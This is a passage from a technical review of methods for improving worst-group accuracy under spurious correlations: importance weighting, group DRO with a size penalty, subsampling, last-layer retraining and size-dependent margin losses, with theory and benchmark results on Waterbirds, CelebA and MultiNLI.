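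Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that gradient descent approaches the max-margin direction for any fixed weights between 1/M and M. After t steps, the distance from that direction is at most proportional to

(ln n + D + M) / (γ* · ln t),

where γ* is the largest achievable margin. D measures how far the weights are from an ideal set concentrated on the examples closest to the boundary. The weights therefore affect how quickly training approaches the limit, but not the limit itself. The approach is also very slow. Because the number of steps enters through its logarithm, halving the bound takes the square of the number of steps, for example a million instead of a thousand. Real training can stop long before the weights have lost their effect.

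Xu and colleagues also show that the weights still affect the solution when no linear classifier can separate the data. The model then has to make some errors, and the weights determine which ones, so part of the solution converges to a finite point that depends on the weights.

When Zhai and colleagues extended the max-margin result to group DRO, they assumed that every example's weight stays above some positive value. The size penalty can violate this assumption because it pushes the larger groups' weights towards zero once all the losses vanish. The theorem does not determine the limit in that case.

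For wide networks with an ℓ2 penalty, their result is weaker with the usual classification loss than with the squared loss. If the training loss falls below ε, the network makes the same prediction as a max-margin classifier that ignores the weights, but only on inputs where that classifier's output exceeds a constant divided by √(−ln 2ε). Reducing the training loss from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowers this threshold by only about a third. Weights could therefore still affect many predictions near the boundary, even when the network fits its training data well.

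### Experiments with networks

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, observed the fading effect in neural networks before these proofs existed. They trained a network to distinguish cats from dogs, using 5,000 photographs of each and weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test photographs the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, the weights had no clear relation to that number.

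The final networks also agreed on individual photographs. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models gave a test photograph the same label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point. Each of the 17 models was a majority vote over nine networks, which removes some random variation and so raises the first figure. Even so, changing the weights seems to have mattered little more than changing the starting point.

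The effect of the weights can last for most of a normal training run. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT to recognise paraphrases, the predictions took more than 100 epochs to settle under the most extreme weights, whereas people usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. This fits the slow convergence in the theory and helps explain why early stopping preserves the effect.

An ℓ2 penalty restored part of the weighting's effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. Byrd and Lipton explain that only the ℓ2 penalty prevents the parameters from growing without limit. They object that the strength of the weighting then depends on a setting unrelated to the target population. Someone who wants dogs to count ten times as much has no principled way to choose an ℓ2 strength that achieves this.

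Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, also preserved some of the weights' effect. In a residual network, the weights still influenced the predictions after 1,000 epochs, but not when Byrd and Lipton removed batch normalisation. They could not identify the mechanism. ResNet50 also uses batch normalisation, which may partly explain why group DRO beat ERM on Waterbirds even under standard regularisation, although the two performed equally on CelebA.

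### Larger models and reweighting

Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested whether reweighting stops working as a model grows. They trained networks of different widths on CelebA with inverse-frequency weights. The narrowest network had a worst-group error of 12.4% in training and 25.6% on test data. As the width increased, the training error fell to zero and the worst-group test error rose above 60%, even though the average test error fell.

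Waterbirds showed the same pattern with a simpler model, logistic regression on random combinations of features from a fixed, pretrained network. With 90 combinations, the worst-group error was 17.7% in training and 26.6% on test data. Among models large enough to fit every training example, the lowest worst-group test error was 42.4%.

Their explanation is that large models tend towards solutions that require memorising few examples. On Waterbirds, a model that relies on the background has to memorise only 240 exceptions among 4,795 photographs. A model that relies on the bird's shape may have to memorise more if shape is a less reliable signal than the background. Reweighting does not change this tendency, because the loss on a memorised example is zero whatever its weight.

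Experiments on artificial data supported this account. With 3,000 examples, of which 90% fitted the spurious correlation, the worst-group test error of reweighted models was 28.5% at the best size and levelled off at around 55% for the largest models. The harm from larger size also depended on the data, and disappeared when the researchers replaced the misleading features with noise or when only half the examples fitted the correlation.

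### Losses for which weights still matter

Wang and colleagues blame the loss function instead of the size of the model. They replace the exponential decay at large margins with a power, so that the loss on an example with a large margin z is roughly 1/z^α. Multiplying by a weight then gives

w / z^α = 1 / (z / w^(1/α))^α,

which amounts to dividing the margin by w^(1/α). Dividing the margin has the same relative effect at 500 as at 5, so the weight keeps its influence as the parameters grow. Wang and colleagues proved for linear classifiers on separable data that the final direction depends on the weights, with larger margins for examples that have more weight. Zhai and colleagues point out that the result also covers changing weights that settle at positive values.

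Inverse-frequency weights can be too weak for such a loss. For α = 1, Wang and colleagues analysed two labels whose examples form separate clusters, where one label has τ times as many examples as the other. The ratio between the two labels' total gradients is about τ / w^(1/3), where w is the weight on the rarer label, so balancing them requires w = τ³. If the common label has ten times as many examples, the rarer label needs a weight of 1,000 instead of the inverse-frequency weight of 10. Under their assumptions, a weight of τ³ lets the test error approach zero in settings where the max-margin classifier has an error of at least one eighth.

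They tested the new loss on two image data sets, training each network until it classified every training example correctly. One data set contained cats and dogs in a ratio of ten to one, and the other was a 2% sample of CelebA with only 33 blond men. The new loss gave higher test accuracy than the usual one on both, by as much as 9 points when the two losses used the same kind of weights. Raising the weights to a power above 1 increased its advantage, but the cube was not practical because the largest powers that allowed stable training were 1.5 and 2.

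Early stopping removed much of the difference between the two losses on the CelebA sample. The new loss is therefore most useful for people who want to train until the model fits all its data, and it is an alternative to the strong regularisation that group DRO relies on.

### Weights that allow for small samples

Inverse-frequency weights depend only on each group's share of the data, so a group of 56 examples among 4,795 gets the same weight as a group of 5,600 among 479,500. Holstege and colleagues argue that these weights are usually too high for small groups when data is limited, because they make the model depend heavily on a few examples.

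They derive the best weight for a linear regression with d features, noise variance σ² and two groups that differ only in their intercepts, by an amount Δ. Let p_tr be the smaller group's share of the training data, p_te its share of the target population and p its share of the total weight in training. For large n, the expected loss is approximately

[p_te · (1 − p)² + (1 − p_te) · p²] · Δ² + σ² · [p² / p_tr + (1 − p)² / (1 − p_tr)] · (d + 1) / n + σ².

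The first term is the error from an intercept that suits one group better than the other, and it is lowest at p = p_te, the standard choice. The second is the error from fitting accidental features of the training data, and it is lowest at p = p_tr, which is ordinary training. The best compromise is

p* = (p_te + η · p_tr) / (1 + η), with η = σ² · (d + 1) / (n · Δ² · p_tr · (1 − p_tr)).

Suppose the groups have 56 and 3,498 examples, σ² and Δ are both 1, and the target population is split evenly. The standard weight on the smaller group is 0.50. According to the formula, the best weight is about 0.42 with 10 features and 0.19 with 100. If the groups have 1,387 and 71,629 examples instead, the best weight with 100 features is 0.47. These figures are rough, especially for the smaller data set, but they show that the number of examples matters as well as the smaller group's share of the data.

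The formula and the size penalty both depend on group size, but the formula lowers the weight of a very small group, while the penalty makes the model fit it more closely. The formula lowers the weight only partly because it minimises an average loss. In the case with 100 features and 56 examples, the small group's expected loss, excluding noise, is about 0.66 at a weight of 0.36 and 0.71 at a weight of 0.50. Increasing the weight above 0.36 makes predictions worse even for the small group. The size penalty can therefore help only if fitting the small group's training examples more closely also improves the model on new ones, as it apparently did on Waterbirds under a strong ℓ2 penalty.

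Since no such formula exists for neural networks, Holstege and colleagues estimate the weights from validation data. Their procedure fits the final layer with the current group weights, calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the validation loss, adjusts the weights and repeats. For group DRO, they choose the weights that minimise the worst group's validation loss. They therefore fit only one weight per group to the worst-group loss, instead of every final-layer parameter, which leaves less room for overfitting.

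The table gives mean worst-group accuracy in per cent over five runs.

| Data set | Method | Standard weights | Optimised weights | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Reweighting | 82.6 | 85.4 | +2.9 |
| | Group DRO | 84.3 | 88.5 | +4.2 |
| CelebA | Reweighting | 85.7 | 87.0 | +1.3 |
| | Group DRO | 85.3 | 89.7 | +4.3 |
| MultiNLI, two labels | Reweighting | 72.1 | 76.1 | +4.0 |
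| | Group DRO | 75.7 | 76.4 | +0.7 |

All six changes are positive, even though the other settings, such as regularisation strength, had been tuned for the standard weights. The validation sets had roughly the same group proportions as the training sets, which is more realistic than the balanced Waterbirds validation set of the 2019 experiments. Extending the procedure to a whole network would take a lot of computation, because it refits the model after every change in the weights.

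The method also needs enough validation data. When Holstege and colleagues repeated the reweighting experiment on smaller samples of CelebA, the benefit of optimised weights peaked at about 10% of the data and shrank at 5%. They attribute the decline to overfitting on the very small validation set. At 5%, that set would contain only about eight or nine blond men.

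## Resampling: repeating small groups or discarding data from large ones

Researchers can change how often each example appears in training instead of weighting the losses. Group-balanced sampling picks a group uniformly at random, then picks an example from that group. Subsampling discards examples from the larger groups once, before training, until every group is the size of the smallest. Training then minimises the ordinary average loss on the remaining examples.

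Group-balanced sampling has the same average gradient as reweighting, but it repeats examples from small groups many times. On Waterbirds, an epoch of 4,795 draws includes about 1,199 from each group. Each of the 56 waterbirds on land appears about 21 times in that epoch, while about 71% of the landbirds on land don't appear at all. Over 300 epochs, each waterbird on land appears about 6,400 times.

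Subsampling removes examples of the larger groups from the data set. It leaves 224 photographs in Waterbirds, 56 from each group. It leaves 5,548 photographs in CelebA, or 3.4% of the training data, and 9,126 sentence pairs in MultiNLI, or 4.4%.

With unlimited data, the two approaches would lead to the same model. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, prove this for any loss. If there are m groups and group g has a share p_g of the population, weighting its examples by 1/(m · p_g) gives

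Σ_g p_g · (1 / (m · p_g)) · R_g(θ) = (1/m) · Σ_g R_g(θ).

Subsampling gives every group a share of 1/m, so it minimises the same sum. Any difference between the approaches must therefore come from the limited number of training examples.

Subsampling also makes the size penalty redundant, because groups of equal size have equal penalties, which have no effect on training.

### Why a large model memorises the small groups

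Reweighting fails on very large models because they tend towards solutions that require memorising few examples. Sagawa and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear classifier. The label y and the attribute a are each 1 or −1. In the majority groups a equals y, and in the minority groups a equals −y. Each example x has three kinds of features:

- a core feature, which varies around y with variance σ_core²;
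- a spurious feature, which varies around a with variance σ_spu²;
- N noise features, which vary around zero and together have a squared length of about σ_noise².

If the classifier can separate the training data, training leads to the max-margin classifier, whatever the group weights. This classifier has the same direction as the weight vector w that minimises ‖w‖² subject to y(w · x) ≥ 1 on every training example. The argument compares the norm a classifier needs to rely on the spurious feature with the norm it needs to rely on the core feature.

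1. **Memorising one example.** If N is much larger than the number of training examples n, the noise vectors of different examples are almost perpendicular. Adding α times one example's noise vector to w raises that example's score by about α · σ_noise² and barely affects any other example. Changing a score by s therefore adds about s²/σ_noise² to the squared norm.
2. **Using the spurious feature.** Suppose σ_spu is close to zero. A weight of 1 on the spurious feature gives every majority example a margin of 1 and every minority example a margin of −1. The classifier has to raise each minority margin by 2, so the squared norm is about 1 + 4 · n_min/σ_noise², where n_min is the number of minority examples. The majority examples add nothing.
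3. **Using the core feature.** If σ_core is 1, the core feature has the wrong sign in about 16% of the examples in every group. Giving it more weight only makes those examples worse, so the classifier must memorise them. The squared norm therefore grows in proportion to n, the total number of examples.

If the minority is small enough, memorising all of it takes a smaller norm than memorising 16% of all the examples. The table shows this comparison for data with the group sizes of Waterbirds, where 240 examples contradict the spurious feature.

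| Feature used | Examples to memorise, all 4,795 | Examples to memorise, subsampled to 224 |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | 240 | 112 |
| Core | at least about 761 | at least about 36 |

On the full data, relying on the spurious feature requires less memorisation than relying on the core feature. Subsampling reverses this order, because half of the remaining examples contradict the spurious feature and there are far fewer majority examples to memorise. The order of the norms also reverses. In units of 1/σ_noise² per training example, the lowest squared norm on the full data is about 0.19 with the spurious feature and 0.46 with the core feature. After subsampling, these values are 1.00 and 0.46.

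Reweighting cannot cause this reversal, because every majority example stays in the training set.

### The theorem and its conditions

Sagawa and colleagues extend the argument to classifiers that combine both features. They prove that, with high probability, the max-margin classifier has a worst-group test error of at least 2/3 under these conditions:

- the minority makes up at most one in 2,001 training examples and has at least 100 of them;
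- σ_core² is at least 1;
- σ_spu² is at most 1/(16 · ln(100 · n_maj)), where n_maj is the number of majority examples;
- σ_noise² is at most n_maj/600²;
- the number of noise features N is large enough.

Without noise features, the classifier cannot memorise anything, and the reweighted classifier has a worst-group error below 1/4. This half of the theorem assumes unlimited data, a minority of exactly one in 2,001, σ_core² = 1 and σ_spu² = 0. A classifier that used only the core feature would have an error of about 16% on every group, so the small model comes fairly close to what the core feature allows.

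The theorem requires extreme conditions, with at least 200,100 training examples and a minority share of about 0.05%, compared with 5% on Waterbirds. It proves that a larger model can do much worse on the worst group even with reweighting, but it does not predict how large a real network must be for this to happen. It also does not directly cover subsampling, so the case for discarding data rests on the comparison of norms and on experiments.

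### What subsampling achieved

On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues trained a large network on the 3.4% of the data left after subsampling. Its test error was 15.1% on the worst group and 11.1% on average. The best reweighted model, a much smaller network trained on all the data, had a similar average error of 11.3% but a much higher worst-group error of 25.6%.

With subsampling, the effect of model size also reversed. On CelebA, Waterbirds and the artificial data, both worst-group and average error fell as the models grew, as expected from the memorisation argument. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that using both a large model and all the data improves average error, but that low worst-group error seems to require giving up one of them.

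### When discarding data helps

Standard learning theory gives no reason to expect that discarding data will reduce worst-group error. Its bounds cover every classifier that fits the training data, and removing examples only adds classifiers to that set, so the bounds get worse. The bound behind the size penalty also gets worse, because C/√n_g rises for every group that loses examples. Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, therefore study only the max-margin classifier, which is the one that training reaches. They find that whether discarding data helps depends on the tails of the data, meaning how often extreme values occur.

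The simplest case has one feature and two classes of different sizes. The max-margin boundary lies halfway between the highest example of the lower class and the lowest example of the upper class. If each class follows a normal distribution, a larger sample tends to contain more extreme values. The most extreme of 3,498 examples is typically about 3.4 standard deviations from the centre, compared with about 2.1 for the most extreme of 56. This moves the boundary about 0.67 standard deviations towards the smaller class, so more of that class's new examples fall on the wrong side. If both classes have 56 examples, the boundary is on average midway between their centres.

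Discarding data brings no benefit when the values are uniformly distributed, because a uniform distribution has no tails. On an interval of length 1, the extremes of 3,498 and 56 examples differ by less than 0.02, so the boundary hardly moves. Chaudhuri and colleagues show that subsampling can be slightly worse in this case.

With four groups, the imbalance tilts the boundary instead of shifting it. Each group can be treated as a ball whose radius is the distance from its centre to its furthest example. When a large and a small group share a label, the large ball contains the small one if its radius is greater by more than the distance between their centres. The max-margin boundary then relies on the spurious feature, as it would if the small group were absent. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that ERM converges to this boundary and that subsampling has a lower worst-group error with high probability.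 When the difference in radius is negligible, ERM converges to the classifier that ignores the spurious feature.

This explanation differs from the memorisation argument, in which the small group's examples affect the classifier, but only through noise. Chaudhuri and colleagues looked for evidence of their mechanism in Waterbirds and CelebA. They reduced the 2,048 features in ResNet50's final layer to the four directions that account for about 99% of the variation, then trained a linear classifier on either all the data or a balanced subsample. Balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 66% to 89% on Waterbirds and from 40% to 83% on CelebA, gains similar to those with all 2,048 features.

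A classifier with four inputs has little capacity to memorise individual photographs, which favours the explanation based on tails. But the network that produced the features had already been trained on the data, so memorisation may have shaped the features. The features had longer tails than a uniform distribution, but this does not show that the tails caused the improvement. On CelebA, balancing lowered average accuracy from 95% to about 90%.

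### Subsampling against group DRO

Idrissi and colleagues compared these simple methods with group DRO, tuning all of them equally. For each method and data set, they tried 50 random combinations of settings, ran each combination five times and selected the best by worst-group validation accuracy. The table gives mean worst-group test accuracy in per cent, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
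|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7 (3.7) | 85.5 (1.0) | 67.6 (1.2) | 61.3 (2.0) | 73.5 |
| Group-balanced sampling | 84.3 (1.8) | 87.6 (1.6) | 69.6 (1.0) | 72.0 (1.9) | 78.4 |
| Subsampling | 85.6 (2.3) | 89.1 (1.1) | 68.9 (0.8) | 71.8 (1.4) | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 (1.1) | 87.1 (3.4) | 78.0 (0.7) | 69.9 (1.2) | 80.5 |

Group DRO's lead comes entirely from MultiNLI. Without that data set, the averages are 82.2% for subsampling and 81.3% for both group DRO and group-balanced sampling. Idrissi and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the three methods on the other data sets.

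They suggest that balancing is too drastic for MultiNLI. Only about 7% of its training pairs contain a negation word, so a classifier has to learn much more than the spurious correlation to do well. Subsampling removes most of the examples it could learn from, whereas group DRO keeps all the data and adjusts the group weights as needed. This is a plausible reason to prefer group DRO when the spurious correlation affects few examples, although the evidence comes from the benchmark that agreed least with others.

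Tuning also matters a great deal. ERM reached 85.5% on Waterbirds here, compared with 63.7% in the 2019 experiments. The later search covered many more combinations of settings, and included the learning rate and batch size as well as the regularisation. Comparing a carefully tuned method with a lightly tuned one can therefore easily produce a difference of 20 points.

The group DRO in this comparison had no size penalty. Idrissi and colleagues' formula contains only the group weights and losses, and C is not among the settings they tuned. Their results therefore show that subsampling matches group DRO without the penalty on three of the four data sets. On Waterbirds, subsampling reached 89.1%, which lies between the 2019 figures for group DRO without the penalty (84.6% and 86.0%) and the best figure with it (91.4%). This is only a rough comparison because the tuning differed.

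### Training without regularisation

Subsampling has a clearer advantage when models train for a long time with little regularisation. Idrissi and colleagues repeated the model selection using only runs with a weak ℓ2 penalty and no early stopping. Average worst-group accuracy fell by 1.5 points for subsampling, 9.4 for ERM, 10.3 for group DRO and 12.0 for group-balanced sampling. Subsampling then averaged 77.3% and group DRO 70.2%.

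The pattern fits the theory, since removing examples can change the solution even when the network fits all its training data. The pattern also gives anyone who lacks the resources to tune regularisation carefully good reason to try subsampling first, as Idrissi and colleagues recommend.

Early stopping makes group-balanced sampling behave somewhat like subsampling, because a short run leaves out many of the majority examples. The best balanced-sampling runs on Waterbirds stopped after three epochs. By then, the network would have trained on each waterbird on land about 64 times but on only about 64% of the landbirds on land.

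Subsampling also takes less time per epoch, with a median of 5 minutes compared with 39 for group DRO. But it did not reduce the total amount of training on Waterbirds, where its best runs lasted about 175 epochs of 224 photographs and group DRO's lasted about 6 epochs of 4,795. Counting repeats, subsampling processed roughly 39,000 photographs and group DRO roughly 29,000. On CelebA, subsampling did reduce the total, to about 45,000 photographs compared with 2.5 million for group DRO.

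### The cost of keeping 56 examples per group

On Waterbirds, subsampling discards 98.4% of the landbirds on land, leaving 56 of the original 3,498 to represent all the group's species and backgrounds. For a single fixed model, the Hoeffding bound on the difference between this group's expected and training loss rises from 0.02 to 0.16, the same as for waterbirds on land, the smallest group. Subsampling thus makes loss estimates for the large groups less precise without adding information about the smallest one.

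The result of subsampling also depends on which examples remain. Stromberg and colleagues retrained the final layers of networks on several public data sets and found that results varied much more between runs with subsampling than with weighting. A single subsampled run on a data set like Waterbirds is therefore weak evidence about the method.

Both approaches also need correct group labels. Suppose that each of two minority groups makes up 2.5% of the data and that 5% of the attribute labels are wrong. Then half of the examples labelled as minority come from a majority group, because the majority is much larger. Stromberg and colleagues derive a formula that puts each minority group's true share after subsampling at about 12.6%, instead of the intended 25%. For a simplified model with unlimited data, they prove that label errors lower worst-group accuracy equally for subsampling and reweighting,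 until both perform no better than ERM when half the labels are wrong.

Balancing only the labels needs no attribute information for training, but it can be worse than not resampling. When Idrissi and colleagues discarded data until all labels were equally common, average worst-group accuracy fell to 69.6%, from 73.5% with ERM. Discarding data this way can create a second very small group. On Waterbirds, it keeps all 56 waterbirds on land but only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water.

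### Retraining only the last layer

A network can learn its features from all the data and use a balanced subset only to retrain its last layer. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, propose this because networks trained with ERM often learn the right features but give them too little weight. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, the worst-group accuracy of a ResNet50 trained on Waterbirds rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. For a network trained without any waterbirds on land or landbirds on water, it rose from 38.4% to 94%.

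Their method, deep feature reweighting, first trains the whole network with ERM, then replaces the last layer with one fitted to held-out data containing equal numbers of examples from each group. An ℓ1 penalty pushes many weights to exactly zero, which removes unneeded features. Kirichenko and colleagues draw ten different balanced subsets, fit a last layer to each and average the weights. This uses more of the large groups' examples and reduces the dependence on one random draw, but it adds no examples to the smallest group.

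The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. Kirichenko and colleagues took the subsampling figures from Idrissi and colleagues. The group DRO figures match the 2019 results, which use the tuned size penalty on the two image data sets.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 |
| Subsampling | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 |
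| Last-layer retraining | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 |

On the image data sets, the results of last-layer retraining and group DRO with the size penalty differ by no more than the sampling error. Retraining required tuning only one setting and did not need group labels for the training data. But it was also trained on validation examples that group DRO used only for tuning. On Waterbirds, these examples included 133 additional waterbirds on land. The advantage of retraining would shrink in a data set whose validation examples are as unbalanced as the training data.

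Other researchers had found that retraining the last layer could help even when the held-out data was unbalanced. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tested whether this was because the network had not already fitted the held-out examples, but their experiments did not support that explanation. Retraining gave no improvement over ERM when the held-out data had the same group balance as the training data, and large improvements when it was better balanced. They also found that two methods that seemed to work without group labels indirectly improved the balance between groups.

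The approach also assumes that the useful features reach the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) argue in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks sometimes discard important attributes before that layer. Retraining a classifier on selected features from all layers significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

### A comparison with eight examples per group

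Most of these experiments had enough data to choose settings reliably, but the *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared group DRO and last-layer retraining on very small data sets. In eight of its nine data sets, each minority group had only 8 of the 800 training images and 2 of the 200 validation images. The ninth, Follicles, is a set of microscope images of ovarian follicles with 93 training images in its smallest group.

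This version of group DRO included the size penalty and adjusted C during training, using a rule from the code of Sagawa and colleagues. A fixed C would be hard to set here. At C = 2, the penalty is 0.71 for a group of 8 and 0.10 for a group of 392. The difference of 0.61 is close to the loss from guessing, 0.69, so training could neglect the large groups almost completely.

Averaged over the nine data sets, worst-group accuracy was 22.3% for the original ERM networks, 35.8% after last-layer retraining and 48.4% after group DRO. Group DRO was ahead on seven of the nine. Last-layer retraining converged within a few epochs, whereas group DRO often needed several hundred.

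The comparison put last-layer retraining at a disadvantage. To give every method the same data, the researchers took the balanced set for retraining from the training images instead of held-out ones, which left 32 images in most cases. They also continued training the existing last layer without regularisation, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues fit a new one with an ℓ1 penalty. In most cases the network already classified all 32 images correctly, so the loss was close to zero and the weights barely changed. On Follicles, where the balanced set had 372 images and the network initially classified only 81.6% of them correctly, retraining reached 70.8% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 66.7% for group DRO.

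The setup was not ideal for group DRO either, because the researchers applied it to networks already trained with ERM instead of using it from the start. With two validation images in a minority group, that group's measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, which makes the choice of settings unreliable for both methods. The study supports group DRO over last-layer retraining when there are very few examples and no held-out data, but it does not isolate the effect of the size penalty because it has no runs with C = 0.

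Counterfactual knowledge distillation, which creates new examples, did better than both. It uses an image generator to alter training images until the network changes its prediction. If a human expert or a more reliable model judges that the true label has not changed, the method adds the altered image to the training set with its original label. Most of these images fall into the minority groups. Average worst-group accuracy rose to 63.4%, but the judge in these experiments was a model trained on balanced data, which is not normally available.

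## Other ways to allow for small groups: margins, limits on weights and held-out data

The size penalty acts only through the group weights. Other methods can use group size to set a larger margin for small groups in the loss on each example, or to limit how much weight those groups receive. One can also measure the generalisation gap on held-out data instead of guessing it from n_g.

### Larger margins for small groups

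The bound that Cao and colleagues derived for each label's error has a main term proportional to 1/(γ_g · √n_g), where γ_g is the label's smallest training margin. With two labels, shifting the decision boundary takes margin from one label and gives it to the other, so γ_1 + γ_2 stays fixed. The best position minimises

1/(γ_1 · √n_1) + 1/(γ_2 · √n_2).

At the minimum, a small shift changes the two terms by equal and opposite amounts, so γ_1² · √n_1 = γ_2² · √n_2. Each margin is therefore proportional to 1/n_g^(1/4).

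For groups of 56 and 3,498 examples, this rule makes the smaller group's margin 2.8 times the larger group's, whereas the size penalties differ by a factor of 7.9. If the two margins add up to 2, they are 1.48 and 0.52. Using these instead of equal margins lowers the smaller group's term from 0.134 to 0.091 and raises the larger group's from 0.017 to 0.032. If the faster 1/n rate applied, the exponent would be 1/3 and the ratio of the margins would be 4.0.

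To enforce these margins, Cao and colleagues subtract an amount Δ_y from the correct label's score z_y before computing the loss:

−ln( e^(z_y − Δ_y) / (e^(z_y − Δ_y) + Σ_{j≠y} e^(z_j)) ), with Δ_y = C/n_y^(1/4).

As with the size penalty, C needs tuning, and a smaller group has to be fitted with a larger margin. The two rules can even require similar relative margins. In the earlier Waterbirds example, where the size penalty uses C = 2 and every group has a total of 0.30, the training losses correspond to typical margins of 3.4 for waterbirds on land and 1.2 for landbirds on land, a ratio of 2.9. But that ratio depends on the total reached in training. The size penalty also acts on a group's average loss, which can be low even when a few examples are fitted badly, while Δ_y applies to every example.

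The experiments concerned rare labels, not groups. In one, the researchers removed 90% of the negative film reviews from a training set. ERM then misclassified 70.8% of negative reviews in the validation data, and reweighting misclassified 42.1%. The margin loss, combined with reweighting that began late in training, misclassified 30.8% of negative reviews and 4.9% of positive ones. Some of that gain came from the late reweighting. Another test used late reweighting throughout and compared size-dependent margins with a single tuned margin for all labels. On eight unbalanced versions of the image data sets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the size-dependent margins gave errors 1.0 to 4.6 percentage points lower than the single margin did.

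### Which changes survive at zero training error

Unlike an added constant, a change inside the loss alters its gradient, but the effect may still fade as the model fits the data more and more closely. Kini, Paraskevas and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, separate the changes that fade from those that last. Their loss for an example in group g with margin z is

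w_g · ln(1 + e^(b_g) · e^(−a_g · z)).

When z is large, this is close to w_g · e^(b_g) · exp(−a_g · z). The additive term b_g then acts like an ordinary weight, and such weights lose influence as margins grow. The factor a_g keeps its influence because it multiplies the margin. For linear classifiers that can separate the training data, Kini and colleagues proved that w_g and b_g have no effect on the limiting classifier. The factors a_g do affect it, because the smallest margin allowed in each group is proportional to 1/a_g.

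The Δ_y that Cao and colleagues use is an additive change to the scores, so its effect would shrink in a linear classifier whose parameters can grow freely. To keep the scores bounded, they fix the lengths of the final features and of each label's parameter vector at 1. They also use an ℓ2 penalty.

Kini and colleagues tested group-dependent factors on Waterbirds with a_g = (n_g / n_max)^0.3, where n_max is the size of the largest group. The exponent lies between the values of 1/4 and 1/3 from the earlier theory. Waterbirds on land, the smallest group, have a factor of 0.29 and so need a margin 3.5 times that of landbirds on land. At the start of training, while all scores are near zero, a_g acts as a plain weight, so this group contributes only 29% of its usual gradient. The full method uses both a_g and b_g because a suitable b_g can offset this reduction.

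The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent after 300 epochs, averaged over ten runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Change to the loss | Without group DRO | With group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.1 (2.2) | 75.2 (2.1) |
| Additive | 70.1 (2.6) | 74.3 (2.5) |
| Multiplicative | 75.4 (2.2) | 79.9 (1.5) |
| Both | 76.7 (2.3) | 78.9 (1.0) |

The multiplicative change alone did as well as group DRO alone, and combining the two added almost five points. The additive change did little, as the theorem predicts. The best result is still about ten points below the 90.5% that Sagawa and colleagues reached with a strong ℓ2 penalty and the size penalty, although the exponent of 0.3 was a guess and was not tuned.

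The benefit may not hold in other settings. *Achieving Group Distributional Robustness and Minimax Group Fairness with Interpolating Classifiers* (Martinez Gil, Bertran and Sapiro, 2024) tested the combined loss on Waterbirds with smaller images and a different network. Group DRO's worst-group error rose from 33.2% with the ordinary loss to 39.9% with the combined one.

The 1/√n_g of the size penalty can also move inside the loss in a form that lasts. Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, describe an earlier method, hierarchical DRO, which trains the model as if each example's internal features could shift by up to r_g = ε/√n_g in the worst direction. With two labels and a linear final layer, the loss becomes

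ln(1 + exp(−(z − r_g · ‖w‖))),

where ‖w‖ is the length of the final layer's parameter vector. The amount subtracted from the margin grows with the parameters, so it never becomes negligible. The method thus keeps the scaling of the size penalty and can still move the decision boundary after the network has fitted every training example.

### Pulling the group weights back

Larger margins and the size penalty both make a model attend more to small groups. Limits on the group weights guard against attending to them too much. Feoktistov, Ignashin and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs*, use a divergence penalty, a term that grows as the group weights q move away from reference weights r. Applied to the average group losses used so far, it changes the inner part of group DRO to

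max_q { Σ_g q_g · L_g(θ) − κ · Σ_g q_g · ln(q_g / r_g) }.

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when q equals r. The best weights are proportional to r_g · exp(L_g / κ). As κ approaches zero, all the weight goes to the worst group, as in ordinary group DRO. A large κ keeps the weights close to the reference. Feoktistov and colleagues introduced the term to stop the weights from collapsing onto one group.

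The size penalty replaces L_g with L_g + C/√n_g, and the two terms have opposing effects. Suppose the training losses on Waterbirds are equal across groups and C = 2. Without a limit, waterbirds on land end up with all the weight. The table shows their final weight under different limits.

| Reference weights | κ | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.1 | 66% | 6% |
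| Equal | 1 | 29% | 23% |
| Group shares | 0.1 | 10% | 58% |
| Group shares | 1 | 1.5% | 72% |

With κ = 1, the limit cancels most of the size penalty's effect. If the reference is each group's share of the data, κ must be below about 0.056 for the penalty to give the smallest group as much weight as the largest. A mild limit can still help, because when all training losses vanish, the penalty alone drives the large groups' weights towards zero. With equal reference weights and κ = 0.1, the limit leaves landbirds on land with 6% of the weight.

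The version in the paper protects small groups even less than the table suggests. It multiplies each group's average loss by the number of groups times the group's share of the data, so that equal weights reproduce ERM. On Waterbirds, this factor is 2.92 for landbirds on land and 0.047 for waterbirds on land, so the average loss on waterbirds on land would have to be 62 times that on landbirds on land for the two groups to get the same weight.

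Feoktistov and colleagues report the best mean result on 11 of 14 tabular data sets, but in those experiments they weighted individual rows and measured overall performance. In other experiments they weighted groups, which were types of attack on an image classifier, computers sharing a training job, or image classes. They did not measure worst-group accuracy on small groups like those in Waterbirds in any of these experiments.

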